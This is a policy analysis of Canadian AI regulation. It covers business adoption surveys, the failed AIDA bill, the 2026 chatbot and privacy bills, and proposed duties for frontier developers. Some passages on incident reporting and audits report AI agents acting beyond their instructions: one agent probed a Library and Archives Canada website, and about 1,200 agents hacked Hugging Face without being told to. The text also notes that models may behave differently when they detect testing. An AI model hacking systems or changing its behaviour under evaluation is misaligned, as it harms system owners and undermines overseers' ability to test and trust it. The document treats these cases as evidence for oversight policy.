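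Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports that two-thirds of businesses had no plans to use AI in the next twelve months. The table gives the main reasons these businesses chose, and each could choose more than one.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | 2024 (%) | 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant to the firm's goods or services | 74.2 | 78.1 |
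| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Privacy or security concerns | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Technology not yet mature | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Too expensive | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Concerns about bias | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Laws and regulations prevent or restrict use | 1.4 | 2.2 |

At most 19 percent of these firms cited distrust, even if privacy, immaturity and bias all count as distrust and no firm chose more than one of them. This survey is far better suited to the question than the trust ranks because it used a weighted random sample of employers and received 9,494 responses. Its weakness is the word "relevant", because a plumber who has considered AI carefully and one who doesn't know that it could handle bookings and invoices could give the same answer.

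The last row, in which hardly any firms blamed the law, is only weak evidence against the claim that regulation slows Canadian AI. Canada had no general AI law to blame, and the firms were asked about using AI, so their answers can't show how a future law would affect companies that build it.

A newer survey asked all businesses what limited their use of AI. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 13.4 percent cited cybersecurity or privacy concerns and 10.6 percent cited cost. Businesses in information and cultural industries cited cybersecurity or privacy most often, at 30.9 percent, but also used AI the most, at 42.3 percent. Likewise, companies with at least 100 employees cited these concerns much more often than those with fewer than five, and were also more likely to use AI.

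This kind of worry is apparently more common among companies that use AI, perhaps because they discover the problems when they try the tools. It may limit how much they rely on AI without stopping them from adopting it. In information and cultural industries, 21.9 percent of businesses also named regulatory concerns. Both sides of the debate over regulation could cite that figure, because a company might give that answer if it finds the rules too strict or if it can't work out what they are.

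### Growth without a general AI law

The share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 percent in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025 and 19.2 percent in 2026. Western Standard reports that a survey for the Privacy Commissioner found a rise from 6 to 16 percent in 2025, and that businesses still used AI mostly for routine administrative tasks. Canada had no general AI law in force in any of these years.

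Adoption tripled without such a law, which refutes the strongest version of the trust argument, that businesses will hold back until Parliament protects them. We can't use these figures to test the milder version, that adoption would have risen faster with good rules, because nobody observed the same economy with the rules in place. AI tools also became more capable over the period, which alone could have produced the rise, so the figures don't show that the absence of a law helped either. They also count a firm that uses one chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

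A better test would compare similar businesses under different rules. Since September 2023, Quebec has required organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Researchers could compare AI use by banks and insurers in Quebec and Ontario before and after that date. Ottawa could also allow a comparison by introducing its planned certification program in one sector before the others. In 2027, Statistics Canada will begin publishing more detailed figures on business use of AI, which should make both comparisons easier.

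The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034. Reaching that target requires an increase of about five percentage points a year, less than Canada achieved in each of the last two years. But in the 2026 survey, 40 percent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If none of them changed their minds, Canada could reach 60 percent only if every other business adopted it. Showing some of the 40 percent a worthwhile use for AI would probably do more to meet the target than increasing trust in AI among firms that already see a use for it.

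### Evidence from European privacy law

The closest well-studied case of a broad digital law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It provides evidence by analogy, since privacy law and AI law impose different duties. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. After subtracting the American change to remove shared trends, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

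Those are large effects, but the study covers only the first months under the law. Some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce it. The American group was also an imperfect comparison. The GDPR binds American companies with European users too, which would make the estimate too small, and some money that left Europe may have gone to the United States, which would make it too large.

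*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps may have had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer attempts should mean fewer successes. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that total app usage would be about a third lower in the long run. The evidence that the GDPR caused the exits and the drop in entry depends heavily on their timing, and other changes to the store in 2018 could have contributed.

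The usage estimate counts against the trust argument. Any increase in people's willingness to use apps because of stronger privacy was too small to prevent a large fall in usage when there were fewer apps. The estimate leaves out the value of the privacy itself, which was the purpose of the law.

These results would apply better to the consumer privacy bill, C-36, than to a law for frontier developers. C-36 is far closer to the GDPR, which covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Many Canadian exporters already follow the GDPR, so a Canadian law that matched it would add little to their costs, while one that differed would give them a second set of duties. The warnings from CIGI and CCIA are therefore much stronger against rules that diverge from foreign ones than against regulation in general.

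### A fixed cost for two companies

The best-known cost figures for the AI Act are forecasts from before it became law. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and then about €71,000 a year to maintain it. MEI's own summary of the Act lists no obligations for minimal-risk uses such as spam filters and video games, so many small firms would pay none of this.

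The middle of that range is about $400,000. For a hypothetical Toronto company with 20 employees and $4 million in annual revenue that sells software for screening job applicants, setting up the system would cost 10 percent of one year's revenue, and maintaining it would cost nearly 3 percent a year after that. For a frontier developer with $40 billion in revenue, the same set-up cost would be 0.001 percent. Even if its products were complex enough to require spending a hundred times as much, the cost would be only 0.1 percent.

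Measuring the cost as a share of revenue understates the problem for a startup that depends on investors' money. If the Toronto company has $2 million in the bank and loses $200,000 a month, it has ten months to find more funding or turn a profit. The set-up cost would use up two of those months.

On the same figures, a rule could pay for itself by replacing customers' own reviews of the software. Suppose that without a common standard, every large customer insists on its own review, and each review costs the company $50,000 in staff time. Eight reviews cost as much as setting up the quality management system. If customers accept proof of the system instead, a company with twenty large customers saves $600,000 after set-up costs, while a company with two loses $300,000. A common standard can therefore help a growing firm with many large customers but hurt a new one with few, and it helps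 neither if customers still demand their own reviews.

### Separate effects on adoption and development

The trust argument is mainly about adoption, while the arguments about compliance costs, departing founders and nervous investors are mainly about development, so both sides can be right about the same law. Suppose Parliament required an independent audit of all hiring software. Employers who had worried about discrimination claims might start buying it, but the Toronto company might be unable to afford the audit, and the employers would buy from an American supplier that could. Adoption would rise, and the government could report progress towards its 60 percent target even though Canada had lost a developer.

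Statistics Canada's surveys of AI use suggest that distrust is a secondary reason for not adopting it. The European studies of investment and new products suggest that a broad law can seriously damage young companies, at least at first. No comparable study has measured how an AI law affects developers in a country of Canada's size. On the present evidence, the government should justify a protective rule by the harm it prevents and treat any increase in adoption as an additional benefit.

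The government can then pay small developers' compliance costs, which, unlike exempting them, would keep the check on their products in place. Covering the full set-up cost for 100 small developers of high-risk systems, at $400,000 each, would take $40 million, less than the $50 million that AI for All gives CAISI. If young companies still closed or moved abroad at a higher rate after the subsidy, compliance costs would be a less likely cause, and the government would have to look at the rule's other effects, such as delays in bringing a product to market.

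## Choosing between one AI law and several targeted laws

Parliament can protect people from AI harms through one general law covering AI systems across the economy, as AIDA would have done, or through several targeted laws that each deal with one kind of product or harm. The government is now attempting the second approach with chatbots and personal data. A general law is more likely to cover harms that nobody foresaw, but companies may struggle to work out what it requires. Targeted laws can give clearer instructions, but they leave some products and harms uncovered.

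### How AIDA would have worked

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote private-sector privacy law. Its main duties applied to companies that built or ran "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to assess whether a system could cause harm or biased output, reduce those risks, monitor the results and publish a description of the system. Harm meant an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss, according to the text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023). Companies would also have had to tell the industry minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to, according to the law firm BLG (2022).

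The bill left "high-impact" undefined. In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent amendments to the parliamentary committee studying the bill. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care and emergency services, court decisions, and policing (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Cabinet could add or remove classes by regulation, without a new law.

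The amendments would also have created duties for general-purpose systems, AI designed for many fields, including some its developers had not considered. Before releasing such a system in Canada, a company would have had to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take measures to reduce the risks and test whether those measures worked. It would also have had to make best efforts to let the public recognise the system's output as AI-generated. A qualified third party would then have checked whether the company had complied. After release, whoever ran the system would have had to keep looking for risks and report serious incidents. If a later change altered the risks, the law would have treated the changed system as a new one.

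Under the original bill, the minister enforced the law and could name a senior department official as AI and Data Commissioner. The amendments gave the commissioner power to enter premises, copy data, test systems and order audits. The commissioner's office would have remained inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix its system. A company that breached its duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5 percent for knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm, and individuals could go to prison for that offence.

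### Why AIDA failed

The most common complaint was that companies could not tell from the bill whether it covered them. When the bill appeared, Blakes, another law firm, pointed out that the bill's duties applied to systems the government had yet to define. Critics also objected that the government had drafted AIDA without a public consultation. In his letter, Champagne thanked stakeholders for their feedback "since tabling C-27", but by then the government was only willing to build on the framework it had chosen.

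Stakeholders also warned that ISED, which promotes and funds the AI industry, would have a conflict of interest if it enforced AIDA. Champagne offered an enforcement office separated from the department's other work. That might have protected investigations, but the minister responsible for the industry's growth would still have decided whether to order a company to act. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* criticised AIDA's exemption for government institutions. The government replied that a Treasury Board directive already governed automated decisions in federal departments, and that AIDA would cover private companies selling systems to police or courts.

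C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, according to Gowling WLG. By then, the committee had had the amendments for 13 months. A clearer text in 2022 might have spared Parliament much of the delay. AIDA's failure also ended the privacy reform, because both were in the same bill.

AIDA's defenders saw the lack of detail as an advantage. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* called the framework a first step towards a new regulatory system. Regulations are quicker to change than statutes, so officials could have kept up with the technology. Champagne added that failing to pass the bill would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years" and make Canada less attractive to investors. He was right about the delay, since Canada still has no general AI law three years later, but the effect on investors is harder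 to establish.

The defenders can also point out that the amendments answered much of the criticism, but Parliament never voted on a version that specified which systems were high-impact and what general-purpose developers had to do. AIDA's history therefore gives much stronger reason to write a general law's main definitions before introducing it than to conclude that such a law cannot work.

### The bills of June 2026

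The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 and Bill C-36 five days later. The table compares them with AIDA. Each maximum fine is the greater of the two figures.

| | AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and operators of high-impact and general-purpose AI | Operators of large or high-risk social media, chatbot and some other online services | Organisations that handle personal data in commercial activities, and federally regulated employers |
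| Main duties | Assess, test and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Reduce listed harms; protect children; publish safety plans | Protect and delete personal data; explain automated decisions |
| Maximum fine | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | $20 million or 5% of global revenue | $25 million or 5% of revenue |
| Enforcer | Commissioner inside ISED, and the minister | New commission whose members cabinet appoints | A division of the same commission |
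| Latest stage | Lapsed in January 2025 | House of Commons committee, December 2026 | Second reading in the House of Commons, August 2026 |

### Chatbots under Bill C-34

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would enact a Digital Safety Act and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service by five tests, all of which a system must meet. It has to:

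- communicate over the internet;
- be available on a website or app that is open to the public in Canada;
- hold human-like conversations in ordinary language;
- be capable of simulating a sustained relationship, such as friendship or therapy;
- generate answers that nobody fully wrote in advance.

ChatGPT should meet the fourth test even if most people use it for homework, because the test is about what a system can do. The duties apply only to services with a "significant number of users", a threshold cabinet will set by regulation, and to smaller services that cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk.

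Operators of these chatbots would have to take adequate measures against seven types of harmful content, including non-consensual intimate images and incitement to violence. They would also have to reduce the risk of four harmful behaviours: posing as a human, posing as a licensed professional such as a doctor, manipulating users into an attachment that isolates them, and encouraging suicide or violence. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available.

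The bill does not require operators to call the police, although the government relies on the Tumbler Ridge shooting to argue for it. The Commission must publish guidelines on when operators "should" notify the RCMP. Operators must include their own criteria for notifying police, and the number of reports they make, in a digital safety plan that they submit to the Commission and publish with sensitive details removed. The responsible minister must start a review within three years of the law taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. These steps would give Parliament the figures it needs to set a sensible threshold, but the report could arrive more than four years after the law takes effect. Until then, each company would still decide for itself when to call the police.

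C-34 covers AI-generated content more narrowly than AIDA would have. It would require only social media platforms to label this content, only where labelling is reasonable, and only for images, video or audio that people could mistake for authentic recordings. AIDA would have put a duty on the developer of the system that generated the content. A developer can mark an image when its system creates it, while a platform has to detect fakes that may carry no mark. Neither approach does much about someone who removes the marking feature from an open-weight model.

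The takedown rule is stronger. A platform must make sexual deepfakes inaccessible in Canada within 24 hours of identifying them or receiving a complaint that it does not dismiss as frivolous. If the platform refuses, the victim can complain to the Commission, which can order removal. The rule covers only images that people could mistake for a real recording, so it would not apply to an obviously artificial image of a real person, however humiliating.

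### How much C-34 leaves to regulation

Bill C-34 repeats some of AIDA's vagueness. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) describes the bill as one of the first Canadian statutes to impose direct safety duties on chatbot operators, but its precise scope will stay unknown until draft regulations appear. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts dozens of key issues that the bill leaves to regulation. One MP defended this by claiming that a bill covering everything would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. The government could partly address the objection to the bill's vagueness by publishing the proposed user threshold before the final vote.

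The bill requires the Commission to consider a social media platform's size and its technical and financial capacity when judging whether the platform's measures are adequate. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a pseudonymous blog post by arcanistzed, points out that the bill lists no such factors for chatbots, and the bill's text confirms this. The omission matters especially to small companies. The bill also protects social media users against measures that unreasonably limit their expression, but it has no matching clause for chatbot users. Parliament could fix both omissions by adding a few lines.

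Opponents object to the bill mainly on free expression grounds. Dehaas, in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*, argues that companies facing large fines will remove lawful material to be safe, including from chatbots' answers. He cites a study of comments that had disappeared from selected political and news pages on Facebook in Germany after the EU adopted a similar law. Lawyers judged 99.7 percent of the comments legal. He gives no comparable figure from before the law, and people delete comments for many reasons, so the study can't show how many disappeared because of the law. But the incentive he describes is real, since the bill penalizes operators for doing too little but not for blocking too much.

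### Who controls the Commission

Cabinet would appoint the Commission's three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause. The Commission would make most of the detailed rules itself. It would answer to the heritage minister, which avoids AIDA's problem of placing the regulator inside the industry department. But cabinet would decide which chatbots are large enough to regulate, and members who want reappointment would have a reason to avoid upsetting the government. Until cabinet has appointed two members besides the chairperson, the chairperson could exercise all of the Commission's powers alone.

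C-34 passed second reading on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, a partisan outlet that opposes the bill. Geist also reports that MPs debated it in October, and that the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that culture minister Marc Miller told reporters he was open to "reasonable" amendments. The bill was still in committee on 5 December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). It then has to pass the House and the Senate, after which cabinet chooses when each part takes effect.

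### Privacy under Bills C-36 and C-22

Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, would replace the private-sector part of Canada's federal privacy law. It would apply to far more businesses than C-34 because it has no minimum number of users. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that it would apply to every organisation that collects, uses or discloses personal information in commercial activities. The bill would also cover employees' data at federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines.

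Bill C-36 would regulate AI mainly through the data AI systems use. WeirFoulds, a law firm, notes that organisations would have to explain automated decisions to the people affected. An explanation could help a rejected borrower spot an error, but not detect bias against a group. The bill would also restrict surveillance pricing, though The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reports that the details are missing.

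Under the privacy part of C-27, the Privacy Commissioner could only have recommended penalties to a new tribunal (Library of Parliament). C-36 gives one body the power to audit companies, issue binding orders and impose penalties (DLA Piper, 2026). That body would be the Commission from C-34, renamed and with a Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner among its officials. This should make enforcement faster, but the same body would both investigate companies and judge them.

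BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* reports that C-36 would transfer oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a body that does not exist yet. The Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament and reports to it directly, whereas cabinet would appoint the new body's members. In *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects to this dilution of the Commissioner's role. C-36 relies on C-34 for its regulator, so if C-34 fails, the government will have to amend C-36 or create the regulator some other way. In late August, Parliament listed C-36 at second reading in the House, well behind C-34.

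Bill C-22, on lawful access, would require electronic service providers to keep metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when, for up to six months so that police can obtain it. C-36, by contrast, gives people more power to have their data deleted. Intruders can steal the data that companies must keep, and this risk matters more as AI makes attacks quicker. If the final law covers chatbot companies, it could help police trace a dangerous user, but it would not require anyone to report that user. HeadTopics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards* reports that senators added privacy protections in late November. The bill still needs third reading in the Senate, and the House must then consider the changes.

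### What the provinces add

The federal government cannot regulate all AI, because provinces have authority over most employment, contracts and local business. AIDA would therefore have applied only to AI in international or interprovincial trade. Provincial law would have mattered even under a general federal law, but it matters more when federal laws are narrow.

Quebec has the most extensive rules. Organisations there must tell people about fully automated decisions and explain what personal information they used and the general reasons for the decision. They must also assess the privacy effects of projects to buy or build information systems that handle personal data, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law*. Alberta and British Columbia have their own private-sector privacy laws, according to MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*.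 Ontario has no such law, but since January 2026 its Employment Standards Act has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job postings when they use AI to screen applicants.

Hiring is an area where provincial law can both fill a gap and split the market. C-36 covers employees of federally regulated companies, which leaves out most private employers. Under Quebec law, a Montréal retailer whose software rejects an applicant has to explain the decision on request. A Toronto retailer using the same software has to mention AI in the job posting but probably doesn't owe the applicant an explanation. The software vendor must prepare for both sets of rules. Its cheapest option may be to follow Quebec's rule everywhere, which would give Ontario applicants some protection that Ontario law does not require. That option would no longer work if other provinces wrote rules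 that conflict with Quebec's.

### Three companies under the two approaches

Under the amended AIDA, an American company with $40 billion in revenue and a chatbot used by millions of Canadians would have needed a risk assessment, tests and an independent check before releasing a new model in Canada. C-34 requires none of these before release, but its rules for conversations are far more precise. The company would have to stop the chatbot from encouraging violence and interrupt a user who announced a plan to kill. If a user only described violent scenes, as OpenAI's staff reportedly saw in June 2025, the company could argue that the user had not expressed an intention. Neither law would have required the company to call the police.

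The Commission could fine this company up to $1.2 billion, or 3 percent of its revenue, for an ordinary violation, and up to $2 billion for defying an order. The Commission can register its orders with the Federal Court, but collecting a fine would be much easier if the company had assets or paying customers in Canada. Fines under AIDA would have been just as hard to collect from a foreign company, so this problem isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

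Suppose Cohere sells a language model to a bank, which uses it to help decide who gets a loan. AIDA would have applied both because the model is general-purpose and because lending falls under access to services. Cohere would have had to assess and test the model, and the bank would have had to monitor its decisions and report serious harm. Of the 2026 bills, C-34 would not apply because the model is an internal tool. C-36 would require the bank to explain automated decisions to borrowers, but would not require Cohere to test for bias.

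Human rights law forbids the bank to discriminate, and from May 2027 Guideline E-23 from the federal banking regulator will require banks to manage the risks of their AI models. The bank would probably pass these requirements on to Cohere by contract. Cohere would then have fewer legal duties but might have to satisfy each bank separately, and a common assessment like the one in AIDA could have been cheaper once Cohere had enough customers. In banking, the targeted approach leaves a small gap in protection because a strong regulator already exists, but many other sectors have no equivalent.

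If a Halifax company with ten employees and $4 million in revenue had adapted a foreign open-weight model and sold it as a hiring tool, AIDA would have classed the tool as high-impact. The company would have had to make sure that the underlying model met Canadian standards, even if the model's foreign developer had never followed them. Duties about training data might have been impossible to meet, because a model's published parameters do not reveal what the developer trained it on. The amendments scaled a company's internal accountability system to its size, which would have reduced compliance costs but not supplied the missing records.

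Under the 2026 bills, the hiring tool faces almost no federal AI rules. If the same company offered a companion chatbot to the public, C-34 would not apply to the chatbot until it grew large or cabinet designated it. The company would then have the same duties as OpenAI and face a maximum fine of at least $10 million, two and a half times its annual revenue. A fine that large is unlikely because the Commission must consider ability to pay when it sets a penalty, but an investor would still notice the risk.

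In these cases, the targeted approach protects chatbot users better than AIDA and costs small developers less, but it protects job applicants less well and imposes no requirements on developers before release. The choice therefore depends partly on which harms worry the government most and whether existing regulators can cover the rest.

### Risks that nobody has listed

The CCLA complains that C-36 lacks any effective protection against AI systems. The broader criticism of the 2026 bills is that they provide no framework for unforeseen risks, such as loss of control. The government replies in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) that regulations will let the Commission adjust companies' duties as new risks emerge.

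The text of C-34 partly supports the government. It lets the Commission add "any other type of behaviour" to the list that chatbot operators must guard against, after publishing a draft and hearing objections. The Commission could add attempts to break into computer systems, or help with making a biological weapon. C-34 already restricts content that gives someone skills to commit terrorism, but its definition of terrorism requires a political, religious or ideological purpose. Adding a behaviour would extend the restrictions to cases without such a purpose, such as helping someone poison people for other reasons.

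However, this power covers only chatbots that are open to the public. An AI agent that carries out a task without conversing with anyone may not be a chatbot service, so the agent that probed the Library and Archives website could fall outside the law. The duties also apply only to the chatbot's operator. If a retailer built a large public chatbot on another company's model, the retailer would be responsible for the chatbot's behaviour, while the model's developer, who controls its training, would have no duty under the bill. C-34 also does not apply to a model that a developer is still testing internally, even though loss of control could begin during that testing.

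AIDA would have covered more of this, but not all of it. Its duties for general-purpose systems would have applied to developers of agents as well as chatbots. But companies would have had to assess only "reasonably foreseeable" uses, which would have done little against dangers nobody foresaw. The continuing duty to monitor systems and report serious incidents would have been more useful. The amendments made clear that the duties began only once a system was on the market, so AIDA also would not have covered a dangerous model that never left an American developer's laboratory.

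The criticism is therefore correct, but reviving AIDA would bring back a large set of rules for hiring, lending and health care just to reach a handful of frontier developers. Parliament could instead keep the two bills and add a short law for those developers, based on AIDA's duties for general-purpose systems and extended to cover testing before release. The Technology Stability Board that Ottawa is exploring might eventually do some of this work. The provinces would still need to address hiring, since a frontier law would not help a rejected job applicant in Toronto.

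### Signs that the targeted approach is failing

Delay would be the earliest warning sign. C-34 lists 31 subjects on which the Commission may make regulations, and the chatbot duties have no practical effect until cabinet sets a user threshold or designates particular services. If cabinet has done neither a year after the bill passes, the government will have repeated AIDA's mistake in a narrower law. Vacancies on the Commission would be a similar warning, especially if the chairperson were still exercising all its powers alone.

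Once the rules are in force, the government should count the serious AI incidents that fall outside every federal statute. A few would be normal. If most of them involved agents, image generators or unreleased models, the chatbot definition would be out of date. The government should also track whether the Commission uses its power to add behaviours when tests reveal a danger, as the government claims it will, or only after people have been hurt.

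The digital safety plans should show whether guidelines are enough to govern when companies report users to the police. If two companies whose chatbots have similar users reported at very different rates, they would still be following their own thresholds, and Parliament would have reason to legislate before the scheduled review. For developers, the warning sign would be a second or third provincial law with its own definition of a chatbot. Canadian companies would then be paying to comply with several sets of rules, a cost that a single federal law would have spared them.

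## Setting duties for frontier developers and testing their models

Bill C-34 would regulate a chatbot once the public in Canada can use it. A frontier rule would apply earlier, to the developer that trains the model, while the company is still deciding whether to release it. This earlier timing makes the rule better suited to severe risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or an agent that gets out of control during testing. But the rule would be harder to enforce, since most frontier developers are in the United States or China.

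The federal government has not proposed such a rule. When reporters asked in September 2026 whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon pointed to the planned chatbot rules and the $150 million for Bengio's research, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*. Neither puts a duty on companies training frontier models. A day earlier, he said safe AI would need "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

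### What each duty would add

A frontier AI law could require developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents, submit to independent audits, protect whistleblowers and give government testers access to their models before release.

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results it would consider too dangerous, and what it would then do. California has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026. Canadians can already read those documents, so copying the rule would give Ottawa little new information, but it would let a Canadian regulator penalise a company for breaking its own framework. The rule's main weakness is that developers write their own standards, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Legislators can limit this problem by listing the risks that every framework must cover.

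Ottawa would learn more if developers had to report incidents. It learned of the AI agent's requests to Library and Archives Canada from Transluce, which had analysed records at Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive, according to *AI agenti pokušali pristupiti sistemima kanadske vlade*, a summary of a Reuters report by the Bosnian outlet RTV SLON. OpenAI disclosed six other incidents in September and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily and could stop.

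A duty copied from California would probably have missed the Library and Archives episode. Developers there must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law limits these incidents to those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Thirteen failed attacks on an archive's website would be hard to fit into this definition. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't check its logs has nothing to report. A Canadian duty should therefore cover any attempt by a developer's agent to break into a computer system in Canada, and require the developer to look for such attempts.

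Independent auditors could catch problems that a developer misses or prefers not to report, if they get enough time and data. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, but BetaKit reports that METR had the full dataset for only two days. METR had to use AI agents to analyse the data, and warned that their biases and hallucinations had affected its findings. A law that required only "an independent audit" would have allowed this arrangement, so a useful law would also have to specify which records the auditor can see and for how long.

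Whistleblower protection would cost little, but it would apply to few people. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). A Canadian law would do little to protect someone like him at a California office, though it could protect employees of Cohere and of foreign developers' Canadian offices. The Criminal Code already forbids employers from punishing employees who report a crime to the police, but breaking a safety promise is not usually a crime. The new protection would therefore have to cover reports to a regulator about breaches of frontier developers' other duties.

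A duty to give testers access before release would help them most, but its value depends on what they receive. They can use the public version of a model to see how it responds to ordinary users, and a version without safeguards to see what it could do if someone bypassed them. Internal logs can also show whether the model behaved differently when it appeared to detect that it was being tested. Developers often give the American government's testing centre versions without safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

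### Canadian proposals

The government's advisers disagreed about whether to legislate. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that industry groups favoured a light touch, while academics wanted Ottawa to legislate immediately. The government asked one task force member, Taylor Owen, to advise on safe AI and public trust. His *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026) made citizen safety a priority but covered AI together with other digital technologies, so frontier developers were only part of its subject.

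AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is more concerned with the frontier. Its paper *Preparing for the AI Crisis* argues that leading laboratories could build AI smarter than humans within one to three years, and that Canada's only option is a global solution, which the country is well placed to lead. In October 2025, AIGS Canada (2025) warned that the government might have less than 18 months to act, a period that ends in April 2027. If that timeline is right, a law that takes as long as AIDA did would come too late. If a global solution is the only option, a Canadian law can't contain the danger alone, but Canada would still need one to carry out whatever countries agreed.

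Bengio, who had urged MPs in 2024 to pass even an imperfect law, told a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that countries like Canada had "a lot to lose" if people used advanced AI unsafely or maliciously. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser at the same meeting said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development.

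Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since signed a declaration that includes several of the duties above. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada and five other countries as signatories on 9 November, along with companies including Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and accepted independent third-party evaluation. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or the United States.

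Canada has neither established nor recognised binding safety standards for frontier models, so the promise of strict compliance has little effect there yet. But if Ottawa adopted such standards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere would have trouble objecting in principle to following them.

Cohere might still object to the details. In September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, criticised Anthropic's request for looser American antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. CityNews quotes him warning that a few Silicon Valley companies could "pull up the ladder behind them". He wanted broader participation and rules based on today's AI and what can be foreseen in the near future. His concern about incumbents writing the rules is reasonable, and it supports giving the job to a public body. But rules based mainly on today's systems could fail to cover an ability that first appears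 in the next model, so testing before release matters.

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology is studying AI, including its safety, and may add proposals of its own. Its final report is due by 31 December 2026.

### Choosing who the law covers

Frontier AI laws usually apply to developers that train a model using more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Some laws add a revenue threshold so that the heaviest duties fall only on large companies.

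| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No minimum | August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than US$500 million for the main duties | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than US$500 million | January 2027 |

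The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, and the American threshold is ten times as high. The EU's is also less rigid, because a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

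training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

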